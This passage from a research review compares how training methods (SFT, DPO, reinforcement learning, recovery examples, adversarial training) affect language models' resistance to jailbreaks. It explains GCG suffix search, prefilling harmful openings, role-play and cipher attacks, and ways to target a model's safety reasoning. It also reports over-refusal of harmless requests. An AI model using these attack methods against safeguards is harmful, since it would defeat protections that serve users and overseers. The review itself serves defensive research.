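The two 1.3-billion-parameter models come closer to an ablation. Meade and colleagues trained both from Sheared LLaMA, a model cut down from a larger one, on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public collection of human preferences between pairs of responses. They used SFT for one and DPO for the other. GCG broke both models equally fast, with a similar final ΔASR, so DPO gave no advantage over SFT. The researchers suggest that the model may have been too small, or the data insufficient, for DPO to work properly.

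Preference data have received too little scrutiny. Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, used a language model to label 49,388 single-turn pairs from HH-RLHF for safety. In 87% of them, the rejected response was safe. Annotators often rejected responses for being unhelpful, so some pairs train the model to avoid refusing. Only 8% of pairs had a safe preferred response and an unsafe rejected one. If the pairs used for the small model were similar, DPO had few opportunities to make harmful responses less likely.

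Cleaner pairs and a larger model don't necessarily help, though. In *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024) filtered HH-RLHF down to 1,367 pairs, each with a safe and an unsafe response, and added 12,260 general pairs. They trained two base models with SFT alone and with SFT followed by DPO. Adding DPO barely changed the share of unsafe responses to plain harmful requests, which went from 10.6% to 10.8% on Gemma 2 2B and from 5.3% to 5.2% on Llama 3 8B.

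In the same study, Zhang and colleagues also trained models to abandon an unsafe response partway through and start again. After SFT on examples of this, Llama 3 did so on 0.2% of the safety test prompts. After DPO on pairs that rewarded it, Llama 3 did so on 50%, and unsafe responses fell to 1.5%. DPO was much better than SFT at bringing out a behavior that the pairs specifically targeted, but it added nothing when the pairs only repeated the contrast between safe and unsafe answers.

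### Tulu 3 and a safety-trained Qwen under a short search

Ehghaghi and colleagues attacked the 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 after each training stage, using a separate suffix for each request and at most ten GCG steps. They similarly compared Qwen3-4B with SafeRL, a version with additional reinforcement learning for safety. The table gives success rates on 200 HarmBench requests, averaged over ten runs, for GCG and for two attacks in ordinary language, PAIR and fixed templates.

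| Model | GCG (%) | PAIR (%) | Templates (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3, base | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Tulu 3, after SFT | 31 | 42 | 50 |
| Tulu 3, after DPO | 52 | 75 | 67 |
| Tulu 3, after RLVR | 54 | 79 | 90 |
| Qwen3-4B | 36 | 98 | 86 |
| Qwen3-4B-SafeRL | 67 | 75 | 83 |

SFT produced nearly all of Tulu 3's resistance, and DPO then removed part of it under every attack. RLVR raised the template attack's success rate by 23 points but made little further difference to GCG, whose change from 52% to 54% is within the margin of error. Results were similar on a second set of 100 requests, where GCG's success rate was 34% after SFT, 58% after DPO and 58% after RLVR. Some of those requests also appear in HarmBench, so this check is only partly independent.

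The developers' own tests showed a much smaller decline. *Tulu 3* (2024) reports that the 8-billion-parameter model averaged 87.2 on six safety tests after DPO and 85.5 after RLVR. These averages alone don't show how much easier the template attack had become.

SafeRL's result is more surprising because its training was meant to improve safety. The training lowered PAIR's success rate from 98% to 75%, but GCG's nearly doubled. Ehghaghi and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the natural-language attacks in SafeRL's training and the token strings that GCG finds. That would explain why the training didn't help against GCG, but not why it made the model more vulnerable to it. They didn't test what caused the increase, but the rest of the training may have changed how the model usually begins its responses or how it reacts to odd text.

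The judge, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, may also be unreliable. In one of the published examples, PAIR rewrote a request about illegal downloads into a question about how to download open-source software. The target gave ordinary instructions, and the judge recorded a successful attack. This kind of error affects PAIR most, because PAIR changes the request itself. It is less likely to affect the results for GCG, which leaves the request unchanged.

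### Search length, data, red teaming and size

A ten-step GCG attack measures something different from a 24-hour search. Each step replaces one token, so ten steps can change at most half of a 20-token suffix, and the result depends heavily on how close the model already was to complying. Some models may comply with the plain request. Ehghaghi and colleagues report total success rates without subtracting requests that succeed without an attack, so part of the increase after DPO could reflect weaker refusals in general.

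Search length could reconcile the two studies if the ranking of the Tulu 3 checkpoints changed later in the search. The SFT checkpoint might resist for ten steps and then fail quickly, while the DPO checkpoint fails early on some requests and keeps resisting on others. A similar reversal occurred under PAIR, where Qwen3-4B was harder to break than SafeRL at low budgets and easier at high ones. But the large gap that Meade and colleagues found was already visible in the first steps of their search, so search length alone does not explain the disagreement. A full-length GCG run on the four Tulu 3 checkpoints would show whether their ranking changes, but no one appears to have published one.

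The content of each training stage offers a better explanation. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* describes a Tulu 3 recipe in which safety data enter during SFT through three collections, which include jailbreak attempts as well as plain harmful requests. The paper's description names no safety collection for DPO, and the reinforcement learning stages add no safety data. In Llama 2 Chat, by contrast, most of the safety work came during RLHF. In both families, resistance grew in the stage that contained most of the safety work, so comparing SFT with preference optimization in these models also means comparing stages with different amounts of safety training.

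Other results also suggest that a later training stage aimed at something other than safety can weaken refusal, whichever algorithm it uses. The OLMo 3 family has published checkpoints for each stage, and *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) tested them on plain safety prompts. On one test, the share of unsafe responses fell from 39.0% for the base model to 3.0% after SFT, then rose to 3.9% for the final standard chat model. On another, it went from 35.4% to 4.8% and then to 9.8%. DPO raised the unsafe rate for both the chat model and the reasoning model. SFT can also weaken refusal if it comes last. When Guan and colleagues fine-tuned models on harmless instructions after safety DPO, the success rate of two written jailbreaks rose by an average of 27 percentage points, although DPO still gave the lowest rates of the methods they compared.

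Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest more specific causes for the decline in Tulu 3. DPO may overfit to a fixed set of pairs that contains few attacks, and RLVR's pass-or-fail rewards may do little to reinforce careful refusals. Both explanations are plausible, but neither was tested in a controlled experiment. A direct test would move the safety examples from SFT to DPO and keep the rest of the recipe unchanged.

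The effect of human red teaming is harder to separate from that of the training algorithm. Meade and colleagues point out that several of the preference-optimized models had been red teamed extensively. Red teaming supplies prompts that earlier versions of a model failed on, and RLHF then trains on them, so models usually get both. Baichuan 2's results in HarmBench showed that the combination isn't enough to produce resistance.

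Model size could explain why DPO didn't make the 1.3-billion-parameter model more resistant, but it can't explain why DPO lowered the resistance of Tulu 3, which is about the same size as the smaller Llama 2 Chat.

### Imitation and reinforcement learning from the same starting point

The comparison that comes closest to isolating the algorithm is on a small reasoning model, which writes out its thinking before it answers. Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, began with the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 and gave it a short round of SFT on about 3,600 examples of reasoning about harmful requests. From that checkpoint they continued in three ways, using the same prompts and matched computation:

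- more SFT, on reasoning and answers written by the larger model DeepSeek-R1
- a version of DPO, on pairs ranked by a reward model
- reinforcement learning on the model's own reasoning and answers

They also trained a model by reinforcement learning with no reasoning in either the initial SFT or the RL. For each method, they trained five models with different shares of harmful prompts, from 10% to 90%, to compare resistance at similar levels of over-refusal.

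Reinforcement learning with reasoning gave the best balance between resisting attacks and answering harmless requests, averaged over four attacks. Reinforcement learning without reasoning did better than SFT with reasoning on this average. Models trained with SFT or DPO hardly became safer as the share of harmful prompts rose.

Under GCG alone, SFT with reasoning resisted better than reinforcement learning without reasoning, while under PAIR the opposite was true. The ranking of training methods therefore depended on the attack, even when the starting point, prompts and computation were closely matched. Reinforcement learning with reasoning was the best method under both attacks.

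Kim and colleagues used GCG to try to make the model write a harmful answer where its reasoning would normally start. The attack often disrupted the format. For the models trained on equal shares of harmful and harmless prompts, the table shows how often the end-of-reasoning marker still appeared and how often the response was safe.

| Under GCG | SFT with reasoning (%) | RL with reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|
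| Responses with the end marker | 91.9 | 68.7 |
| Safe when the marker appeared | 82.7 | 92.8 |
| Safe when it did not | 78.9 | 83.8 |

These figures imply that GCG succeeded on about 18% of requests after SFT and 10% after reinforcement learning. The attack disrupted the format of the reinforcement-learned model more often, but that model was safer whether or not this happened. Sometimes it wrote a harmful answer in place of its reasoning, then closed the reasoning and gave a safe final answer. The evaluation counted only the text after the marker that ends the reasoning, so it recorded these responses as safe even though the harmful text was visible to anyone who could read the reasoning.

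This is good evidence that the method of training can affect resistance to GCG. It doesn't completely isolate the effect of the objective, because the two methods inherently use different responses. SFT trained the model to imitate another model's reasoning, while reinforcement learning reinforced the model's own. *Beyond SFT* (2025) found that the source of the imitated reasoning matters. One set of safety examples improved a model derived from DeepSeek much more than IBM's Granite, because the examples were closer to the first model's usual output. Kim and colleagues also expect that a stronger attack, with more computation or a better target, would break all of their models more often.

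The choice of reward mattered as much as the use of reinforcement learning. In early runs, the researchers used only harmful prompts and rewarded only safety. The reward quickly reached its maximum, the model's reasoning got shorter, and it began to refuse harmless requests. They avoided this by adding harmless and ambiguous prompts with a separate reward for helpfulness.

### Changes within DPO

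Two models trained with DPO can differ greatly in resistance. Kumar and colleagues changed how DPO uses its training pairs. They started with three models whose refusals others had deliberately removed, so that the models had to learn safety again. They cleaned two public preference datasets and kept 10,931 of 92,840 pairs for training, each with a safe and an unsafe response.

Standard DPO presents preference pairs in random order. The new method, Staged-Competence, starts with easy pairs. A pair is easy if the model's response before training is closer in meaning to the safe response than to the unsafe one. Training moves through three groups of increasing difficulty and gradually adds the harder pairs within each group. After each group, the current model becomes the new reference model $p_{\text{ref}}$.

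The table compares the two methods under attack. For GCG, Kumar and colleagues optimized suffixes on the original release of each model, with its refusals intact, and then tried them on the retrained versions, so this was a transfer attack between closely related models. They ran PAIR, the gradient-free suffix attack BEAST, and a random search over suffix tokens directly on each retrained model. The last two columns give the averages for those three attacks, which are derived from the published averages over all the attacks.

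| Starting model | GCG transfer, standard DPO (%) | GCG transfer, staged (%) | Direct attacks, standard DPO (%) | Direct attacks, staged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 23.6 | 10.4 | 34 | 25 |
| Qwen3 8B | 31.6 | 13.4 | 49 | 40 |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 16.4 | 2.7 | 34 | 9 |

The staged method lowered every success rate, and over-refusal stayed near zero. But for Llama 3 and Qwen3, the improvement was smaller when the attacker could optimize on the retrained model. Transferred suffixes succeeded less than half as often as before, while direct attacks kept at least 70% of their success rate. Suffixes fitted to the original model may fail just because the staged method moves the model further from the original. Running GCG directly on the retrained model would be a better test, but the study doesn't do this.

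The direct attacks were also fairly light, covering only 40 requests, and the random search ran for 80 steps with no restarts. Kumar and colleagues call this search adaptive because it optimizes against each model, but they didn't redesign it around the staged training. On Llama 3, the difference under PAIR was within one standard deviation across training runs.

The term "reordering" understates the method, which also trains in stages and updates the reference model. The combination worked much better than either change alone. Only sorting the pairs from easy to hard lowered the success rate of transferred GCG attacks from 23.6% to 18.1% on Llama 3 and from 16.4% to 9.3% on Yi, but hardly changed it on Qwen3. Using stages and updating the reference model, but shuffling the pairs within each stage, raised the rate on Qwen3 slightly, from 31.6% to 34.3%.

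Updating the reference model also loosens the penalty that keeps DPO near its starting point, because each stage penalizes distance only from the latest model. The model can therefore move a long way in total. By the end of training, the staged method separated safe from unsafe responses about 2.5 times as strongly as standard DPO. Some of the improvement may come from this extra movement rather than from the order of the pairs. To check, a researcher could run standard DPO with a penalty weak enough to reach the same separation, then repeat the attacks.

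*Mission Impossible* changed the reference in another way. For harmful requests, its version of DPO adds a reminder to follow ethical standards to the reference model's prompt. The reference model then gives more probability to safe responses, so staying close to it pulls the model less strongly towards harmful ones. With the same starting model and preference data, this small change to the objective lowered the success rate of every HarmBench attack tested, though the average was still high at 37%.

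*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* applied the same SFT and DPO twice to each of 75 one-billion-parameter base models. The resulting 150 models differed in how often the same set of about 3,200 jailbreak prompts worked on them. Pretraining data accounted for about 49% of the variance, the particular pretraining run for 32%, and the order of the post-training examples for 19%, though these estimates are imprecise. The training algorithm can't explain any of the differences because it was the same throughout. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) found that narrow habits Tulu 3 learned in SFT generally persisted through DPO and RLVR, but some became stronger and others weaker in no simple pattern.

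The name of the algorithm is therefore a poor guide to resistance. The reasoning-model experiment suggests that it can matter whether training imitated responses, compared them or rewarded the model's own, but the name leaves out which requests the training covered, whether the rejected responses were actually unsafe, how far the model could move from its reference, and how later training changed the result. Among released models, preference optimization for safety usually came with more safety data and more human testing. Its use is therefore a sign of extensive safety work in some families, which may be why it appeared to cause the resistance.

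## How the model is taught to refuse

Almost every ordinary safety example pairs a harmful request with an immediate refusal. These examples teach a model how to begin a refusal, but none of them shows a response that starts to comply and then refuses. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, argue that this gap helps explain why attacks such as GCG work. When they trained a model to refuse even after a harmful opening, GCG succeeded much less often. Other researchers have since trained models to refuse at any point in a response, to unlearn the harmful text itself, or to reason about safety before answering.

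### The shallow-alignment argument

Qi and colleagues call safety training shallow if it mainly changes the first few tokens of the response. Write $x$ for a harmful request and $h$ for a harmful response with tokens $h_1, h_2, \dots$. The probability of the whole response is

$$p(h \mid x) = p(h_1 \mid x)\; p(h_2, h_3, \dots \mid x, h_1).$$

Training can make this product very small by lowering only the first factor. In the extreme case, the first factor is zero and the second is one, so the model never starts the harmful response but would certainly finish it if something else supplied the first token. GCG targets the opening, which is the part of the response that shallow training changed.

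A model that can switch to a refusal partway through its answer should therefore resist GCG better. Suppose a suffix gets the model to begin by agreeing, but the model has a 2% chance of switching to a refusal at each later token. The chance that it writes 100 more tokens without switching is $0.98^{100}$, or about 13%, so the attack would usually fail even though it produced the opening it was optimized for.

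Ordinary training does little to teach a model to refuse after it has started a harmful answer. People don't naturally write half a harmful answer followed by a refusal, so supervised fine-tuning data contains few if any such examples. In RLHF, a model that reliably opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so training rarely penalizes what would come after one.

### Evidence that refusal depends on the first tokens

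Refusals are very uniform. On HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful requests, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat opened with one of two stock phrases 96% of the time. Such phrases reduce harmful responses even in models with no safety training. The Llama 2 base model gave harmful responses to 69% of the requests, but only to 2% when Qi and colleagues started its response with "I apologize, but I cannot" and let it continue. For the base version of Gemma 7B, the rate fell from 85% to 1%. A base model has already learned from ordinary text that instructions rarely follow an apology, so safety training could prevent many harmful responses just by making the apology likely.

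That shows a shortcut exists, though not that real training takes it. To find out, Qi and colleagues compared each chat model with its base model, token by token, on harmful answers written by another model. At position $k$ they measured the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models' predictions:

$$D_k = \sum_{v} p_{\text{chat}}(v \mid x, h_{<k}) \,\log \frac{p_{\text{chat}}(v \mid x, h_{<k})}{p_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, h_{<k})},$$

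where $v$ runs over the vocabulary and $h_{<k}$ is the harmful answer up to that point. Suppose the base model agrees with probability 0.8 and refuses with probability 0.2. If the chat model's probabilities are 0.01 and 0.99, the divergence is about 1.5. If they are 0.78 and 0.22, it is about 0.001. For both Llama 2 and Gemma, the divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than later on.

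This is suggestive, but earlier work that Qi and colleagues cite found that chat and base models also converge as a response gets longer when safety isn't involved. Any two models' predictions may become more similar as the preceding text grows. Prefilling is a more direct test because it shows what the model does after a harmful opening. When the researchers supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, Llama 2 Chat gave a harmful response 42% of the time. With 40 tokens, it did so 57% of the time.

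The best evidence comes from a fine-tuning experiment. Training Llama 2 Chat on 100 harmful examples raised its rate of harmful responses from 1.5% to 88.9%. Qi and colleagues repeated the training with a penalty for moving away from the original model's predictions, strong for the first five tokens of the response and weak for the rest. The rate then rose only to 4.6%. With the weak penalty at every position, it reached 86.2%, so the strong penalty on the first five tokens preserved nearly all of the model's refusals.

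These results count against depth as the explanation for the differences between released models. Llama 2 Chat is shallow by this measure, yet it was the most resistant ordinary model in HarmBench. Its advantage over models such as Vicuna probably comes from how strongly it avoids opening with agreement, since it is poor at returning to a refusal once its response starts that way. Vicuna could be shallower still, but Qi and colleagues did not test it. Shallow alignment is still a good explanation for why GCG can break Llama 2 Chat at all.

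### Training a model to recover

To test whether more depth brings more resistance, Qi and colleagues wrote what they call safety recovery examples. Each contains a harmful request, the first $k$ tokens of a harmful answer, and then a refusal $y^+$. The result reads strangely, because the response breaks off in the middle of a sentence to refuse. They fine-tuned Llama 2 Chat to minimize

$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log p_\theta(y^+ \mid x, h_{\le k})\big] + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log p_\theta(y' \mid x')\big].$$

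The first term teaches the model to refuse after a harmful start. The second term preserves the model's ordinary behavior, with $x'$ a harmless request and $y'$ the original model's response to it. The researchers used 256 harmful requests and set $\alpha = 0.2$. Half the time $k$ was zero, which gives an ordinary refusal, and otherwise it was a random number from 1 to 100.

The table shows attack success rates before and after this training. In the sampling attack, the attacker generates responses under many sampling settings and keeps the most harmful one.

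| Attack | Llama 2 Chat 7B (%) | With recovery examples (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Prefilling, 5 tokens | 42.1 | 2.8 |
| Prefilling, 40 tokens | 57.0 | 4.5 |
| GCG, HEx-PHI requests | 36.5 | 18.4 |
| GCG, AdvBench requests | 65.6 | 19.0 |
| Sampling, HEx-PHI requests | 54.9 | 11.3 |

The researchers ran GCG directly on each model, optimizing one suffix over 50 requests for 500 steps. They repeated the search ten times and averaged the three most successful runs. Selecting the best runs partly explains why the original model looks so much weaker here than in the experiments of Meade and colleagues. It also makes the improvement more convincing, because the second column shows the average of the attack's best runs on the new model too.

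Recovery training therefore reduces GCG's success, as the argument predicts. But GCG's success rate on HEx-PHI only halved, while prefilling's fell by more than 90%. This is probably because prefilled text affects only the start of the response, whereas a suffix stays in the prompt while the model writes the rest, so it may weaken the later refusal as well as the first one.

The experiment has two limits. Meta has not released Llama 2 Chat's safety data, so Qi and colleagues could only add recovery examples to a finished model, and they don't know what the examples would do in training from scratch. The new model also received other extra safety training, including ordinary refusals. A copy trained on the same 256 requests with only ordinary refusals would show how much of the gain came from the recovery examples.

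GCG also kept its usual target, and recovery training is designed so that reaching that target isn't enough. An adaptive attacker would change the target, for instance by optimizing for a longer stretch of the harmful answer or by penalizing the later refusal. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that adaptive attacks may succeed. A late refusal may also come too late if the dangerous part of an answer is as short as a single name or number.

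The model became only slightly less useful. Its win rate against an older OpenAI model on a test of general helpfulness fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. That test is not designed to detect over-refusal, so the result doesn't show whether the model also began to break off harmless answers.

### Refusal at any point in a response

Yuan, Jiao and colleagues (2024) independently reached a similar diagnosis in *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe*. In 99.5% of refusals by the 8- and 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 chat models, the refusing words came within the first five tokens. Yuan and colleagues add that such an early decision is poorly informed, because the model has only the request to judge by. A disguised request may look harmless until the model begins to answer it.

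Their method, decoupled refusal training, has a loss with two parts:

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log p_\theta(y^+ \mid x, h_{<k})\big] \;-\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{|h|} \log p_\theta(\text{“sorry”} \mid x, h_{<t})\Big].$$

The first part is essentially the recovery example again, with the harmful answer cut off at a random point. The second trains the model to make "sorry" the next token at every position in the harmful answer. For a 200-token harmful answer, the first part trains the model to switch to a refusal at one position, and the second at 200. The second part includes the first position, so the method strengthens the opening refusal as well as later ones.

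This comparison is fairer than the one on Llama 2 Chat. Yuan and colleagues trained two copies of each base model on the same 60,000 helpful examples. The training data for one copy also included 6,000 ordinary safety examples. The other copy's data included 3,000 harmful requests, each with a safe and a harmful response, which also makes 6,000 request–response pairs. People then judged the models' responses to six attacks.

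| Attack | Llama 3 70B, ordinary (%) | Llama 3 70B, decoupled (%) | Mistral 8×7B, ordinary (%) | Mistral 8×7B, decoupled (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request disguised as code | 86.0 | 21.5 | 67.0 | 32.0 |
| PAIR | 76.0 | 24.0 | 84.0 | 34.0 |
| Role-play template | 41.0 | 1.5 | 42.5 | 2.5 |
| Cipher role play | 51.5 | 0.0 | 90.5 | 0.5 |
| Chat template removed | 95.0 | 4.0 | 94.5 | 4.5 |
| AutoDAN | 74.0 | 2.0 | 84.0 | 2.0 |

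The form of the refusals made a very large difference when the amount of safety data was held roughly fixed. The method also helped a finished chat model, cutting PAIR's success rate on the chat version of Llama 3 70B from 36% to 2%. In one example, a role-play prompt asks for a refusal in one voice and an answer in another. The retrained model begins the second voice's answer by agreeing, then apologizes and stops.

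None of the six attacks is GCG. AutoDAN comes closest because it uses the model's own probabilities to evolve a prompt, but its prompts are readable text. The drop from 74% to 2% is encouraging, but it doesn't show how the model would respond to an optimized string of nonsense tokens. Average scores in mathematics, general knowledge and instruction following barely changed (from 81.9 to 81.4 for Llama 3 70B). As with Qi and colleagues' test, these scores don't measure whether the model refuses harmless requests that only look harmful.

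### Separating the examples from the loss

Recovery examples can be combined with different training objectives, so part of the benefit might belong to the objective. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, examined this, starting from a complaint about DPO. DPO scales its push on both responses by a factor

$$w = \frac{\rho_h^{\beta}}{\rho_s^{\beta} + \rho_h^{\beta}},$$

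where $\rho_s$ and $\rho_h$ are the probabilities of the safe and the harmful response, each divided by its probability under the reference model. At the start both ratios are 1 and $w$ is one half. Suppose training makes the harmful response a thousand times less likely and leaves the safe one where it was. With $\beta = 0.5$, the factor falls to about 0.03. DPO has then almost stopped raising the probability of the refusal, although the refusal is no more likely than before.

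The dual-objective method gives each response its own term:

$$-\log p_\theta(y^+ \mid x, h_{<k}) \;-\; \frac{2}{\beta}\log\sigma\!\left(-\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(h \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(h \mid x)}\right).$$

The first term trains the model to refuse on recovery examples, and its effect doesn't weaken as the gap between the two responses grows. The second lowers the probability of the harmful response, which is a form of unlearning. A weighted version emphasizes the tokens that matter most for turning back to a refusal, such as "cannot". It gives more weight to tokens to which a DPO-trained model assigns a higher probability than the reference model does.

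Zhao and colleagues applied the methods to the chat versions of Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 2B, using 400 harmful requests and 400 harmless ones. The table's last column shows the share of requests the models refused on XSTest, a set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Each cell gives Llama 3 first and Gemma 2 second.

| Training | GCG transfer (%) | Prefilling (%) | Over-refusal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
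| None (original model) | 30.7 / 19.0 | 54.7 / 34.6 | 40.9 / 42.2 |
| SFT on recovery examples | 14.3 / 15.6 | 7.1 / 1.0 | 39.6 / 40.0 |
| DPO | 13.3 / 14.8 | 21.0 / 6.0 | 45.6 / 43.8 |
| Dual objective | 9.3 / 10.6 | 5.5 / 0.9 | 40.7 / 40.7 |
| Dual objective, weighted | 9.3 / 10.3 | 3.4 / 0.5 | 44.0 / 44.0 |

The second and fourth rows use the same kind of examples but differ in the unlearning term. Adding this term lowered GCG's success rate by five percentage points on each model, or about 20 of the 400 test requests. The gain is modest, and the test was weak because the researchers optimized every suffix on the original model and reused it on the retrained versions.

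To separate the effect of the examples from that of the loss, Zhao and colleagues trained each method with and without the harmful prefixes. Every method did much better with them, though DPO benefited less than supervised fine-tuning. But they ran this comparison only against the prefilling attack, which the prefixes imitate almost exactly. They justify this by arguing that success under prefilling reliably indicates general robustness. Their own results give reason to doubt that, because supervised fine-tuning on recovery examples was far better than DPO against prefilling on both models, and slightly worse against GCG. The prefixes clearly teach a model to recover from a prefilled start, but it is still unclear how much they add against GCG beyond what any further safety training adds.

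The same study supports the idea that training objectives differ in how far into a response they change the model's predictions. DPO changed them mostly at the first few tokens, while supervised fine-tuning on recovery examples changed them more evenly along the response. The deeper changes helped little against attacks that build up to a harmful request over several turns. On Llama 3, the success rate of these attacks fell from 52% to 51% after supervised fine-tuning on recovery examples and to 45% with the weighted method.

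Recovery examples did not increase over-refusal, but the weighted version raised it by two or three points. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a random cut sometimes falls before the harmful answer becomes harmful, so the model learns to refuse after innocent text. The over-refusal rates in the last column are also puzzlingly high. A later study measured 6.4% on the same test for the closely related Llama 3.1 8B, so only the differences within the table are very informative.

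### Reasoning about safety before answering

Recovery training takes effect only after a response has gone wrong. A model that reasons before answering can instead work out what a request would lead to before deciding whether to answer. In the comparison by Kim and colleagues described above, reinforcement learning taught such reasoning better than SFT or DPO did. The researchers also tried SFT on better examples, generating 16 pieces of reasoning per prompt and keeping the eight that scored highest under the reward used for reinforcement learning, but the resulting model was still not very resistant.

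In some of their failed GCG attacks, which targeted the start of the reasoning, the model wrote the agreeing opening and then switched straight to a refusal, with no reasoning. This looks just like the recovery that Qi and colleagues trained for, but nobody had given this model examples of half-finished harmful answers. In other cases, it kept reasoning without finishing and wrote nothing harmful. Reinforcement learning alone may have taught the model some ability to recover, perhaps because it practiced on its own varied attempts, some of which went wrong.

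The model also varied the length of its reasoning with the request, averaging about 290 tokens for requests for hate speech, which are easy to recognize, and 457 for requests for advice that needs a qualified professional. Training on a larger share of harmful prompts shortened the reasoning and increased over-refusal.

In *Reasoned Safety Alignment*, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave the reasoning a fixed form called Answer-Then-Check. The model first summarizes the answer it would naturally give, in one to five sentences, even if the request is harmful. It then checks the summary against a list of safety policies. Finally it answers or refuses, and the user sees only this last part. This resembles Yuan and colleagues' point about information, because a disguise can hide the purpose of a request, but the purpose tends to be obvious in the answer.

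The training set has 80,426 harmful and harmless examples, more than half of them written in the style of a jailbreak. The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B. The first column averages results across seven written jailbreaks and the plain requests, and the last gives refusals on XSTest. "Ordinary refusals" means fine-tuning on WildJailbreak, a public collection of 262,000 examples that supplied most of the prompts for the new set. STAIR-DPO is another method that trains a model to reason about safety.

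| Training | Average attack success (%) | PAIR (%) | Over-refusal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 34.7 | 41.9 | 6.4 |
| Ordinary refusals | 15.1 | 31.0 | 5.2 |
| STAIR-DPO | 5.4 | 12.1 | 36.0 |
| Answer-Then-Check, SFT | 4.2 | 9.9 | 2.8 |
| Answer-Then-Check, RL | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.8 |

Answer-Then-Check lowered both attack success and over-refusal, which is unusual. Reasoning alone doesn't guarantee both improvements, since STAIR-DPO, which also uses reasoning, resisted the attacks almost as well but refused more than a third of the harmless requests. Answer-Then-Check slightly lowered average scores in mathematics, coding and general knowledge, by about two points after SFT and four after RL.

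The second and fourth rows differ in several ways, including the prompts and the models that wrote the responses. Cao and colleagues reduced these differences by training a model on 63,000 examples built only from WildJailbreak prompts. It still resisted several jailbreaks better than the model trained on all 262,000 ordinary examples, so the form of the response matters, not just the choice of prompts.

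Reasoning about safety seems to matter more than drafting an answer first. Using the same 80,000 prompts, the researchers also built their own version of deliberative alignment, an OpenAI method in which the model checks the request against safety policies without drafting an answer. This model withstood 84.7% of transferred PAIR prompts and 95.5% of prompts from a persuasion-based attack, compared with 89.8% and 96.8% for the Answer-Then-Check model. Both models had the same over-refusal rate on XSTest.

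Cao and colleagues then tested how much data the method needs by training Qwen2.5 7B on 100, 500, 1,000 or 5,000 of the examples. With 500, the model was already about as safe as with the full set. They trained on the small sets for 15 passes instead of two, but the model still saw far fewer examples in total. The test covered only plain requests and three written jailbreaks, so it does not show that 500 examples are enough against GCG.

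A check can also lead to a supportive response instead of a refusal. The researchers used 524 examples to train the model to respond this way to requests about self-harm. On 153 test prompts, most of them disguised by a jailbreak, two language-model judges preferred its responses to a flat refusal in 88% to 95% of cases.

### Attacks on the reasoning itself

Cao and colleagues ran GCG directly on their SFT model, for 500 steps on each of 50 requests. The model resisted better than both the original model and the one trained on ordinary refusals. But the test was lenient, because the attack's target was a single word of agreement, placed where the safety check begins. The model could write that word and still carry on with its check.

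A stronger attack would keep the format intact and target the conclusion, so that the model drafts a harmful answer and then declares it safe. The prefilled false verdicts in *Beyond Safe Data* give some reason to expect that this would work better. Kim and colleagues suggest a related target, the beginning of a line of reasoning that leads to a harmful answer. They also explain that attackers have not optimized for the final answer because the reasoning can run to more than a thousand tokens, and including all of it in GCG's loss would make the search require too much computation. Part of the measured resistance of reasoning models may therefore come from the computation the attack requires, and would shrink if attackers found a more efficient way to search.

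Harmful text can also appear in the model's reasoning. After SFT, the summary in Answer-Then-Check can contain harmful content because the training examples include summaries of harmful answers written by a model without safety training. A company can filter out the summary before the user sees it, but anyone who runs an open-weight model can read it. Cao and colleagues' RL version rewards the model for a safe summary as well as a safe final answer, and its summaries stayed largely safe under several written jailbreaks.

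## Adversarial training

Adversarial training attacks the model while it learns and trains it on whatever the attack finds, whereas none of the methods in the last section trained on optimized suffixes. R2D2, the best-known version for language models, reduced GCG's success on HarmBench's 200 standard requests to zero. It is much less effective against attacks in ordinary language, and it makes the model refuse many harmless requests.

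### A min-max problem

Write $x$ for a harmful request, $S$ for the set of changes an attacker may make to the input, and $\mathcal{L}(\theta; x, s)$ for a loss that is large when a model with weights $\theta$ goes along with the request after change $s$. Adversarial training looks for the weights that solve

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{s \in S}\, \mathcal{L}(\theta; x, s)\Big].$$

The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the most damaging input change for the current weights. The outer minimum is the training, which adjusts the weights so that this change does little harm. The most damaging suffix depends on the weights, so the attack has to search again as the model changes.

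Adversarial training comes from image recognition, where the attacker may change each pixel only slightly, so that the picture still looks the same to a person. Mazeika and colleagues point out that attacks on language models have no such limit, since the attacker may add any text. In their view, adversarial training therefore restricts what a language model will write, whereas it makes an image model's output less sensitive to small changes in the input.

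Collecting attacks once and fine-tuning on the fixed set takes less compute. But the model can then learn to refuse those strings while remaining vulnerable to others, because training doesn't generate new attacks. Jain and colleagues tried training on a fixed set of harmful prompts in 2023, and Mazeika and colleagues describe the outcome as negative. *MixAT* (2025), which combines several kinds of adversarial training, compares the two approaches directly. When the researchers generated all the attacks in advance on the original model, the share of requests on which at least one of several attacks succeeded rose from 12.5% to 25% on Zephyr and from 25% to 52.5% on Llama 3 8B. These figures pool GCG with attacks in ordinary language, so they don't show how much updating the attacks matters for GCG alone.

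### How R2D2 works

A full GCG attack takes far too long to repeat at every training step. Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense (R2D2), which Mazeika and colleagues introduced with HarmBench, spreads the search over the whole training run. It keeps a pool of 180 test cases, each with an attack string and a target opening, and repeats the following steps 500 times:

1. Draw 8 test cases from the pool.
2. Run five steps of GCG on each, starting from where the last search on that test case stopped and using the current model.
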